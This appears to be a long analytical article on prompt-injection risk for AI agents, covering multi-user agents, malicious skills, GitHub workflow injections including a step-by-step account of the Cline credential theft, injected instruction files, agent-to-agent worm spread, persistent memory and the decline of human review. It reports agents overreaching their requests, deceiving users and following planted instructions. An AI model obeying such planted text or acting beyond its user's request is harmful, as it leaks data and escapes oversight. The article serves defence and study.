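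Yang, Bibi and colleagues ran each model only once per instance, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run. Each rate for one model and one kind of attack comes from 15 or 30 runs. An attack that works 5 percent of the time would fail in all 30 runs about one time in five. GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort, while most other models ran at high or maximum effort. The attacks didn't adapt to the model, the tasks came from only three professions, and the secrets and permissions were invented. The broad differences between kinds of attack are more reliable than the ranking of the models.

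With these reservations, we can use the average success rate in the earlier arithmetic. If each hostile writer plants one instruction and it succeeds 23 percent of the time, each account has a 0.005 × 0.23 = 0.00115 chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one account causes harm is then 2.3 percent for an agent that reads text from 20 accounts and 21 percent for one that reads text from 200. Both figures would be higher if hostile writers tried several times.

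### Agents that serve several people

In a shared workspace, an agent may also take direct orders from several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in this situation. The agent receives each message with its sender's name and the rules about who may do what. Users give their instructions openly rather than hiding them in a document, so this isn't prompt injection. It should be easier to handle than prompt injection, because the agent is told who wrote each message.

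In one test, an agent received requests from two to ten people of different ranks, with instructions to follow the higher-ranked person when requests conflicted. Conflicts made nearly all the models less accurate at carrying out the requests they should have accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 percent.

In another test, the agent guarded a confidential resource that only people on a list were allowed to see. Others tried to get the information through pressure, role-play or false claims of permission. Yang, Zhu and colleagues scored privacy (the share of unauthorised users who learned nothing) and utility (the share of authorised users who got what they asked for).

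| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9% | 60.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected the secret almost perfectly but failed about four in ten legitimate requests. Protection also weakened during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 percent in the first round to 91.1 percent in the tenth, so a test with a single question would have overestimated how well it protected the secret.

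Adding people didn't always increase leaks. The researchers reran the test on four models with the attacker as the only person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less in this version, but the other three leaked more. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32 percent of conversations when alone with the attacker and in none when legitimate users were also present. Yang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users' messages reminded the model of the policy. A larger group gives an attacker more accounts to use, but whether it also makes the agent more likely to leak depends on the model.

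All four models became less useful to authorised users when attackers were present, so an attacker can disrupt a shared agent even without getting any information from it. GPT-5.2 served 99.5 percent of authorised requests when only authorised users were present and 60.3 percent when attackers were there too.

### Skills from strangers

An agent is meant to obey what a skill's author writes. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a malicious author adds an instruction to an otherwise useful skill. The researchers used 23 skills and ran 202 pairs, each combining an injection with a user's task, on coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

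Some of the injections were plainly harmful, such as an instruction to delete the whole file system or to encrypt the user's files and send the password away. In single runs, models carried these out between 8.5 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3 percent (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the time, with Opus 4.5 at 15.9 percent. Moving the malicious line within the file often changed the result, so an attacker who tries several positions can succeed more often than these rates suggest.

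Other injections were harmful only in some circumstances. An instruction to back up every edited presentation to a certain server is sensible if the server belongs to the user's firm and theft if it belongs to the skill's author. Without further information, models followed such instructions in 41 to 79 percent of runs. Schmotz and colleagues then added a rule to the agent's standing instructions that either forbade the action or approved it. An agent that understood authority would follow the injection 0 percent of the time under one rule and 100 percent under the other. The averages for three models were far from both:

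| Rule given to the agent | Followed the skill's instruction | Followed it when the attacker also wrote part of the skill's description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action approved | 43.1% | 50.1% |

The rules made some difference, but the models still disobeyed an explicit ban in a quarter of cases and ignored an explicit approval in more than half. The last column is higher because the agent loads each skill's description at the start, before it reads the user's request. The average increase is 10.6 percentage points in the paper's text but 14.1 in its table, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Hiding the malicious step in a script also helped the attacker, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. The success rate for injections that depended on circumstances rose from 53.8 to 71.8 percent.

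Installing a skill therefore adds at least one writer with unusual influence. If the skill updates itself, anyone who can change the published version is also a writer, and the user may not know who they are.

### Limiting what writers can do

The most direct way to reduce the risk is to let fewer people write to the material an agent reads. If a firm of 200 people splits a shared space into ten separate spaces of 20, the number of routes falls from 39,800 to 3,800. The chance that a given agent reads a space with a hostile account falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. The chance that the firm has a hostile account somewhere is still 63 percent, but that account can reach only 19 other people's agents.

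The right to create new files may deserve the closest attention. In APEX-Harm, Yang, Bibi and colleagues compared putting malicious text in a new file with adding it to an existing file that the agent had opened in an earlier run. With a new file, the attack succeeded in 50 percent of runs on GPT-5.6 Terra and 75 percent on Gemini 3.6 Flash. With an existing file, it never succeeded on GPT-5.6 Terra and succeeded in 10 percent of runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash. It often failed because the agent didn't read that part of the file. Each setting had only 20 runs, and an attacker might find a better place for the text, but the result suggests that guests who can add files are more dangerous than guests who can only edit existing ones.

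Limiting who can write slows people down. Someone in sales who notices an error in an engineering document has to ask an engineer to correct it, and a contractor has to wait for an employee to upload a drawing. People also find ways around these limits. If the contractor emails the drawing instead, its text arrives through a channel that even more people can write to.

Giving guests a separate folder keeps most of the collaboration. Clients and contractors can write there, and employees' agents don't read it by default. In the example with 15 employees and five guests, this cuts the chance of a hostile writer from 12 to 3 percent. But the agents then miss a client's latest corrections unless someone copies them over, and copying a file also copies any instruction hidden in it. A firm could instead open the guest folder with an agent that can't see anything else, but that agent couldn't compare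 the client's draft with the firm's own records, which may be the reason for using an agent.

A stricter measure limits the agent to the rights that all relevant writers share. If W is the set of people whose text is in the context, including the user, then the agent may do only what is in

⋂ Priv(i), for all i in W

This rule prevents anyone who writes into the assistant's context from using the assistant to do something they have no right to do themselves. Once the supplier's invoice is in the context, the assistant can no longer search the bookkeeper's mailbox, because the supplier has no right to search it. The assistant could still summarise the invoice, but it couldn't check the invoice against earlier emails, which the bookkeeper often wants it to do.

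The agent loses more of the user's rights as it reads text from more people. If each writer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding a right that the user holds, the agent keeps that right 59 percent of the time after reading text from five other people, and 12 percent of the time after 20. A single comment from a guest can reduce the agent's rights to those of the guest. The rule also requires the system to record reliably who wrote each passage and track the source of each value as it moves through the system.

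Firms can choose a looser version that limits only where the agent may send data. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that such limits can contain leaks to unapproved outside destinations. It also proves that if the check ignores what the agent sends and how much, the limits can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both approved and visible to outsiders. The shared folder in APEX-Harm poses a similar problem inside a firm, since the agent needs permission to write there and the hostile colleague can read it.

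Ignoring requests from lower-ranked people has had mixed results. Yang, Zhu and colleagues kept only the requests from the highest-ranking users and removed the rest before the agent saw them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the remaining requests rose by 15.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, though that drop could be due to chance. They suggest that the filter simplified the agent's choice but could also remove context it needed. The filter also used perfectly accurate information about everyone's rank, which a real one wouldn't have, and users whose requests were removed got nothing from the agent.

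## How automation carries an injection further

The bookkeeper asks her assistant to summarize the supplier's invoice, and she sees the summary afterwards. Many agents now work without a user who makes the request or sees the result. A stranger's bug report can start them, other agents read their output, and their notes stay in use long after the session ends. Each of these arrangements can carry planted text further than a single supervised run would.

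### Runs that a stranger can start

GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. Projects there can have workflows, which are scripts that run automatically after an event such as someone opening an issue. Many workflows now call an agent to sort new issues or review proposed changes. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's.

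An attacker who wants to reach Copilot through a mailbox has to wait for a user to ask a question that retrieves his email. With a workflow like this, the agent starts as soon as he opens an issue. The exposure rate, e, is close to 1, because reading the issue is the agent's whole task. The miss rate, m, probably rises too, since no user is watching.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, is the best-documented case. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start it, and Claude could run shell commands on the temporary computer that GitHub provided, according to the company's account by Rizwan (2026), *Post-mortem*. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw within days. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes how a single issue could lead to the credentials for publishing Cline:

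1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells Claude to install a helper package. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package, which immediately runs the attacker's code. Claude has no chance to inspect it first.
3. The code fills the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that its workflows share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the older entries to make room, and the code puts altered copies in their place.
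4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another workflow loads the altered copies to build Cline's nightly test version. The attacker's code now runs alongside the publishing credentials and can send them out.

Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The sorting workflow could read the code and write to issues but not publish, though the shared cache gave it a way to reach a workflow with publishing rights.

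Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour. By then someone else had probably exploited the flaw. Bargury searched an archive of public GitHub activity and reported in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) that an account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first i, had opened an issue with such a title on 28 January. The title copied Khan's tests, which he had run in a public repository. The attacker closed the issue five minutes later and renamed it "user error".

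After Khan's disclosure, Cline replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers install software packages. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was a line that also installed OpenClaw. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Automated build systems probably made some of those downloads, so the number of people affected is unknown.

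Opinions differ on how serious this was. Likhith, whose company sells protection against such attacks, stresses that OpenClaw can run commands and read the whole disk. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Rizwan says nobody accessed user data and Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless package.

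One link in the chain is inferred. Khan calls the issue workflow only "the most obvious path" to the credentials. Bargury is confident that the owner of the fake account stole them, but he reconstructed the events with an AI tool and could not recover the deleted script that the issue led to. None of the three accounts of the incident includes a record of what Claude did on 28 January.

### How many workflows have the same flaw

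*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that traces where an outsider's text can go in a workflow. The researchers ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI, and it flagged 519. They confirmed by hand that 496 of these, or 3.7 percent of all the workflows tested, were exploitable. In 86.5 percent of the exploitable workflows, an attacker could carry out the injection by writing in an issue's title or body.

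Another 362 workflows had a similar path but blocked strangers from using it. Most relied on a check built into the ready-made component that called the model. But only 21 of the 1,033 components that Wang, Hou and colleagues examined could check who was calling.

These counts show where an attack could get through, but not how often a model would follow the injected instructions. Isbarov and colleagues measured how often models did so by running real workflows in temporary repositories. Most newer models resisted when the attack was in an issue or in the description of a proposed change. All four attacks failed against the three Claude models, but one succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash.

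Attacks through project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, worked much better. An outsider can include such a file in a proposed change. The workflow downloads the change for review before anyone has accepted it, and the agent loads the file's instructions as if they came from the project's owner. Of the nine models, only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks of this kind.

In one of these attacks, the file told the reviewing agent to ignore comparison operators in security code, saying that another team checked them. Claude then missed a weakness that it had reported without the file. The agent didn't call an unusual tool or send any data out, so a check on its actions would have found nothing wrong.

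The good results for issue text are weaker evidence than they look. Khan's title worked on Opus 4.5 in every attempt, so a different wording or workflow can make a large difference. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times per model, and they calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43 percent.

Simulated tests are even less reliable for this purpose. Of 14 attack routes that worked in live workflows, AgentDojo predicted that ten would fail. Its simulated computer doesn't contain the login data that a real workflow leaves on disk, so an agent that follows an instruction to steal it finds nothing.

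### Assistants that offer help unasked

Some personal assistants look through a user's notes and history and suggest a product or next step without being asked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested whether a seller who knows nothing about the user could exploit this by controlling only the text about its own product. The seller plants text instructing the assistant to keep the product in view, connect it with information about the user, and offer help such as a set-up checklist.

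GPT-5 was the assistant, and six other model set-ups, one of them also based on GPT-5, played the users. In each of three test environments, every simulated user faced 144 decisions with neutral product text and the same 144 with the planted instructions. The instructions raised the share of decisions favouring the seller's product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

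The users were models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. The product also always met the user's basic requirements, though it was sometimes worse or more expensive than the alternatives. The user made the final choice every time, but this gave little protection. The assistant had argued for the seller's product based on the user's own needs, using information the seller never saw.

### When one agent writes for another

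Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has one agent that reads invoices and another that makes payments. The supplier's hidden sentence is an instruction to report a change of bank, so the reading agent writes to the paying agent, "This supplier has a new account number." The message doesn't show that the supplier is behind it, and a filter that checks incoming documents doesn't check messages between agents.

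The receiver can also be an ordinary script. In 419 of the 496 exploitable workflows, an attacker could influence a model's answer that a later script used. Wang, Hou and colleagues found an example in OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex. The workflow gave the model the text of a new issue and asked it to choose labels, and a script applied whatever labels the model returned.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attacks on a six-agent system that analysed companies' financial filings. One agent coordinated the others, which retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its assigned role.

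| Where the attack entered | Success with rules in the prompt only | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and other tool results | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The coordinating agent's decisions | 28% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all from 2024, and report the highest rate among the three for each kind of attack. Current models may well do better, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the rates themselves. Messages from other agents worked less often than planted documents did, which doesn't support the idea that agents trust one another more than they trust documents.

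In Chang and colleagues' Enron test, however, attempts to steal SSH keys succeeded far more often when several agents shared the work. When a misled agent rewrites an injection, it can remove the odd wording that might have helped the next agent detect it.

Designs that allow this are common, at least in research. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic schemes for trading with language models and found that ten pass free text between agents with different roles.

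### Instructions that outlast the session

Many agents save notes about a user or project and load them at the start of later sessions. The supplier's invoice could contain an instruction telling the bookkeeper's assistant to remember the new account number for all future payments. A month later, the assistant would find the number in its own notes, with the invoice no longer in its context, and could easily mistake the note for something the bookkeeper had said.

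According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), training models to rank their developer's instructions above outside text doesn't directly address injected text that returns later from a file the agent's own software loads, sometimes during a scheduled run.

It is hard to say how often a saved instruction takes effect in a later session. Wen and colleagues measured persistence within a single run and found that instructions that arrived early succeeded most often. The live workflow tests are more relevant, because an agent also loads a project instruction file at the start of a session. Isbarov and colleagues put identical text either in such a file or in the description of a proposed change. Among the seven models that the files could mislead, the text succeeded in the file but failed in the description in ten of 14 comparisons.

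An agent might therefore be more likely to follow an injection in a saved note than in the original document, if the software loads notes with the same authority as project instructions. This is an extrapolation, because the attacker supplied these files directly and no agent had saved them. But a malicious instruction file that a project accepts would be present in every later run.

The cumulative risk from a saved instruction grows each time the agent loads it. If the instruction has a 2 percent chance of causing harm in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action over 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The chance is probably lower in practice.

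### When planted text spreads

If a misled agent passes the instruction on, the next agent may do the same. Let b be the number of other agents that each misled agent passes the text to, and r the probability that each of them follows it and passes it on in turn. One misled agent then produces b × r new ones on average, and the spread grows on average when

b × r > 1

The 31 percent success rate for messages between agents in Paul and Nandy's test can serve as a rough value for r. It is probably too high, because they counted any action outside an agent's role as a success, and passing the text on is a more specific action.

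If each misled agent writes to two others, b × r = 0.62. Each round then misleads fewer agents than the last, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.6. If each writes to five others, b × r = 1.55, and the tenth round misleads about 80 new agents on average, provided enough agents remain. Even then, about 29 percent of outbreaks would die out by themselves, often because none of the first five agents contacted obeyed.

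An agent that nobody cleans up can pass the text on many times, which increases b. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this with a clearance rate, γ, the share of misled agents that someone or something restores in each cycle of interaction. If each agent contacts k others per cycle, its condition for lasting spread works out as

k × r > γ / (1 − γ)

At the paper's baseline of k = 5 and γ = 0.05, r only has to exceed about 1 percent, because a misled agent stays misled for 20 cycles on average and makes about 100 contacts in that time. At the success rates in the paper's experiments, the model settles with 95 to 97 percent of agents misled at any moment.

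These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The 5 percent clearance rate is a guess at the effect of occasional human oversight. The model also treats every contact as an independent chance of success, but repeated attempts on the same agent tend to fail for the same reason. On the other hand, real networks often have a few members with very many contacts, as an agent that coordinates dozens of others would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that the epidemic threshold in such networks falls towards zero.

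Researchers have shown that the individual steps are possible. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent within one system. Morris II, another early demonstration, used an email that made each assistant leak data and forward the text to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports three-step chains across different agent platforms.

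All of these were laboratory experiments, not outbreaks among agents in everyday use. The Cline attack happened outside a laboratory, but its spread wasn't self-sustaining. It began with one agent and ended with another, OpenClaw, installed on other people's computers. The attacker published the release himself with a stolen token, and the installed copies of OpenClaw didn't pass the instruction on.

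### Measures against each route

The obvious precaution is to keep credentials out of runs that strangers can start. Isbarov and colleagues tested this and other measures on nine attacks and five harmless reviews.

| Measure | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Harmless reviews that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
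| Delete .md files, such as CLAUDE.md, from the proposed change | 3 | 4 |
| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line and had no downside in the test, but it can't stop an attack from influencing the agent's decisions. Of the two attacks that survived the first three measures, one got the agent to approve a bad change and the other only increased the project's bill for model use. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from strangers. However, it also excludes newcomers, whose issues and changes may be the reason for having the agent. Requiring a person to approve each run beforehand has a similar drawback.

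Cline's case shows that a run without publishing credentials can still be dangerous if it shares storage with one that has them. Cline has since removed the cache from all workflows that handle publishing credentials. It has also replaced its permanent npm token with a proof of identity tied to a particular workflow run, so attackers no longer have a long-lived token to steal.

When agents pass messages to each other, it helps to record where each statement originally came from. Paul and Nandy had each agent sign its messages and attach a record of the task and of everyone who had contributed. This cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31 to 2.8 percent. A signature alone proves only which agent sent a message, and a misled agent can sign a false one. The record of contributors would show the paying agent that a new account number came from the supplier. The tests used a fixed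 set of attack texts, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might succeed more often.

When the next step needs only a simple answer, the system can reject free text. Wang, Hou and colleagues recommend accepting only labels from a fixed list in workflows like the one at OpenAI. An attacker could still cause a wrong label but couldn't pass a sentence to the next step.

Limiting how many other agents each agent may write to reduces b. At r = 0.31, three contacts keep b × r at 0.93, while four raise it to 1.24. The limit has to cover everything a misled agent sends before someone notices, or that agent will still reach the others, but more slowly.

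Expiry dates do the same for stored notes. In the example with a 2 percent chance of harm per session, deleting the note after five sessions cuts the overall risk from 64 to 10 percent. In the AgentWorm model with five contacts per cycle, raising the clearance rate from 5 to 50 percent raises the success rate an attacker needs from about 1 to 20 percent. Expiry would also make the assistant forget things the bookkeeper wanted it to remember, so she would have to repeat them.

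A firm could instead review notes before the assistant relies on them. But "Supplier's account number has changed" looks like any other note, so a reviewer can judge it only if the assistant has also saved its source. If the note included "from the supplier's invoice", the bookkeeper would know to phone the supplier before paying.

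## What is lost when fewer actions are reviewed

The bookkeeper can phone the supplier in time only if her assistant shows her the payment before making it. This is an example of review, which here means that a person checks an action before it takes effect, or a result before anyone uses it. Let r be the share of actions that someone reviews, and d the share of bad actions that a reviewer catches. If review is the only check, the miss rate is

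m = 1 − r × d

Suppose the bookkeeper catches 80 percent of the bad actions she reviews (d = 0.8). If she reviews every action, m is 0.20. If she reviews a random one in ten, m is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, or 4.6 times as high. Firms often cut review so that agents can do more work. If the assistant also runs ten times as often, and each run is as likely as before to produce a bad action, the expected harm is 46 times as high. The 80 percent, the one in ten and the tenfold increase are assumptions.

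The result depends heavily on d. Since m can't exceed 1, ending review multiplies m by at most 1/(1 − d). This limit is 20 for a reviewer who catches 95 percent of bad actions, 5 for one who catches 80 percent, and 1.1 for one who catches 10 percent. Ending review therefore removes a lot of protection from a firm with careful reviewers, but little from one whose reviewers approve nearly everything.

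### How much people review

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works. The best figures on how users respond to such requests come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code.

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since users who reject a plan may just want the work done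 differently. Still, people do seem to read plans.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as allowing any command.

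Users also review less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in can limit the damage from a long series of bad actions, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

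Some of this decline comes from fatigue, though growing trust could also play a part. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. A vendor that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could therefore widen an agent's permissions because its users are tired.

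Review of finished work has also declined, at least at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer. The firm measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that it has accepted. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm did not reach its goal until the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

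| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Reviewers also wrote comments on about two thirds more pull requests, but these made up a smaller share of the total. Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment. If those silent approvals count as review, r fell to 0.68; otherwise, it fell to 0.21.

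Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and security incidents. It would probably also miss a planted weakness, since the program can still work and give nobody a reason to reverse the change. The firm gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so review may have declined less elsewhere.

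### How much reviewers catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own work may do better. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The drop after 50 prompts is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same all session. However, the testers who reached that point may have been faster and less careful than the rest.

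Reviewers do better when they can see what an action will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the bookkeeper's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The recipient and the file name are both fine, so an ordinary permission prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

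The researchers had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
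| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Half the requests were harmful, which probably made reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work, where they might approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one appears. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the summary did no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

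In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these extra actions. No attacker was involved, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful (88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight), so some approvals were deliberate.

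We can put these catch rates into the formula to see how much m rises when review falls from every action to a random tenth:

| Reviewers | Bad actions caught (d) | m rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 1.7 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 75.8% | 3.8 |

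None of these groups reached the 80 percent in the first example. Ten times as many runs still means ten times the expected harm, whatever share of attacks reviewers catch. At these rates, the growth in runs adds more risk than the loss of review does.

People find it harder still to notice when an agent is deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 participants used agents compromised by an attacker. Only 2.7 percent correctly identified the deception, although 75.3 percent had felt confident about recognising AI risks. Identifying a deception is harder than refusing a suspicious command, so this figure isn't a value for d, but it suggests that a user is unlikely to find the problem by reading the agent's own account of its work. As the APEX-Harm tests showed, an agent can also deliver correct work after taking an unauthorised action.

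Public reports of damage include failures of both r and d. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. They judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, so nobody reviewed its actions. In 31, the permission prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. Some reports belong to both groups. One prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever code that file contains.

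Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection. More often, the agent pursued the wrong goal (76 reports) or did more than the user had asked (50). The reports come mainly from people who complained online, so they don't measure how often review fails. A late check may be useless, since 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

### Whether fewer prompts are safer

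If each review request makes people a little less attentive to the next, they could catch more bad actions with fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. Safety was highest when the system sent the reviewer a moderate share of actions, and lower when it sent all of them.

A simple example gives the same pattern. Suppose d = 0.9 − 0.8r, so a reviewer who sees hardly any actions catches nearly 90 percent of the bad ones she sees, and one who sees everything catches 10 percent. The share of all bad actions she catches is r × d:

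- If she reviews a tenth, she catches 8 percent.
- If she reviews half, she catches 25 percent.
- If she reviews everything, she catches 10 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the best value of r depends on how quickly people tire. But even with fatigue this severe, reviewing a random tenth of actions is slightly worse than reviewing all of them badly. Reviewing fewer actions helps only if reviewers' attention recovers enough to make up for the actions that nobody sees.

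Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that removing harmless prompts makes people more careful. In one version, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and left ten for the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, compared with 59.6 percent for people who decided on all 18 actions. With 44 and 34 people in the two groups, this difference may be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

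In another version, users set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For 81 percent of the rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the two rates aren't fully comparable, because users who had chosen "never" didn't see those actions.

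The argument for keeping approval prompts is that a person may know things the software can't. Wang, Li and Tian point out that requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague to settle every later question, and that the missing information may be known only to the user. For example, a new account number on an invoice is correct if the supplier has changed banks. The bookkeeper can phone the supplier to check, but a model that has only the invoice and her request can't.

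Even a reviewer who misses most bad actions can reveal an attack. If an attack produces ten bad actions and a reviewer has a 13.6 percent chance of catching each, the chance that she catches at least one is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or 77 percent. The other actions may already have done harm, but the firm then knows it has a problem. If nobody reviews anything, the attack can continue until the damage becomes visible some other way. The 77 percent figure assumes that the chance of catching each action is independent of the others, but a reviewer who has stopped reading will probably miss all ten.

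A sandbox reduces prompts without asking anyone to judge less carefully. Commands can run freely inside it because they can't reach anything outside, so the user has to decide only when the agent wants to go beyond it. Wang, Li and Tian cite an Anthropic figure of 84 percent fewer prompts with this method. An agent that used to ask 50 times would ask eight times, and the user would have seen far fewer prompts by the point at which Anthropic's testers caught only 5 percent. For review, the main drawback of a sandbox is that some ordinary work fails inside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to switch it off.

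### Review by a second model

A second model can check every action without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, has such a model check risky kinds of action before they run. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

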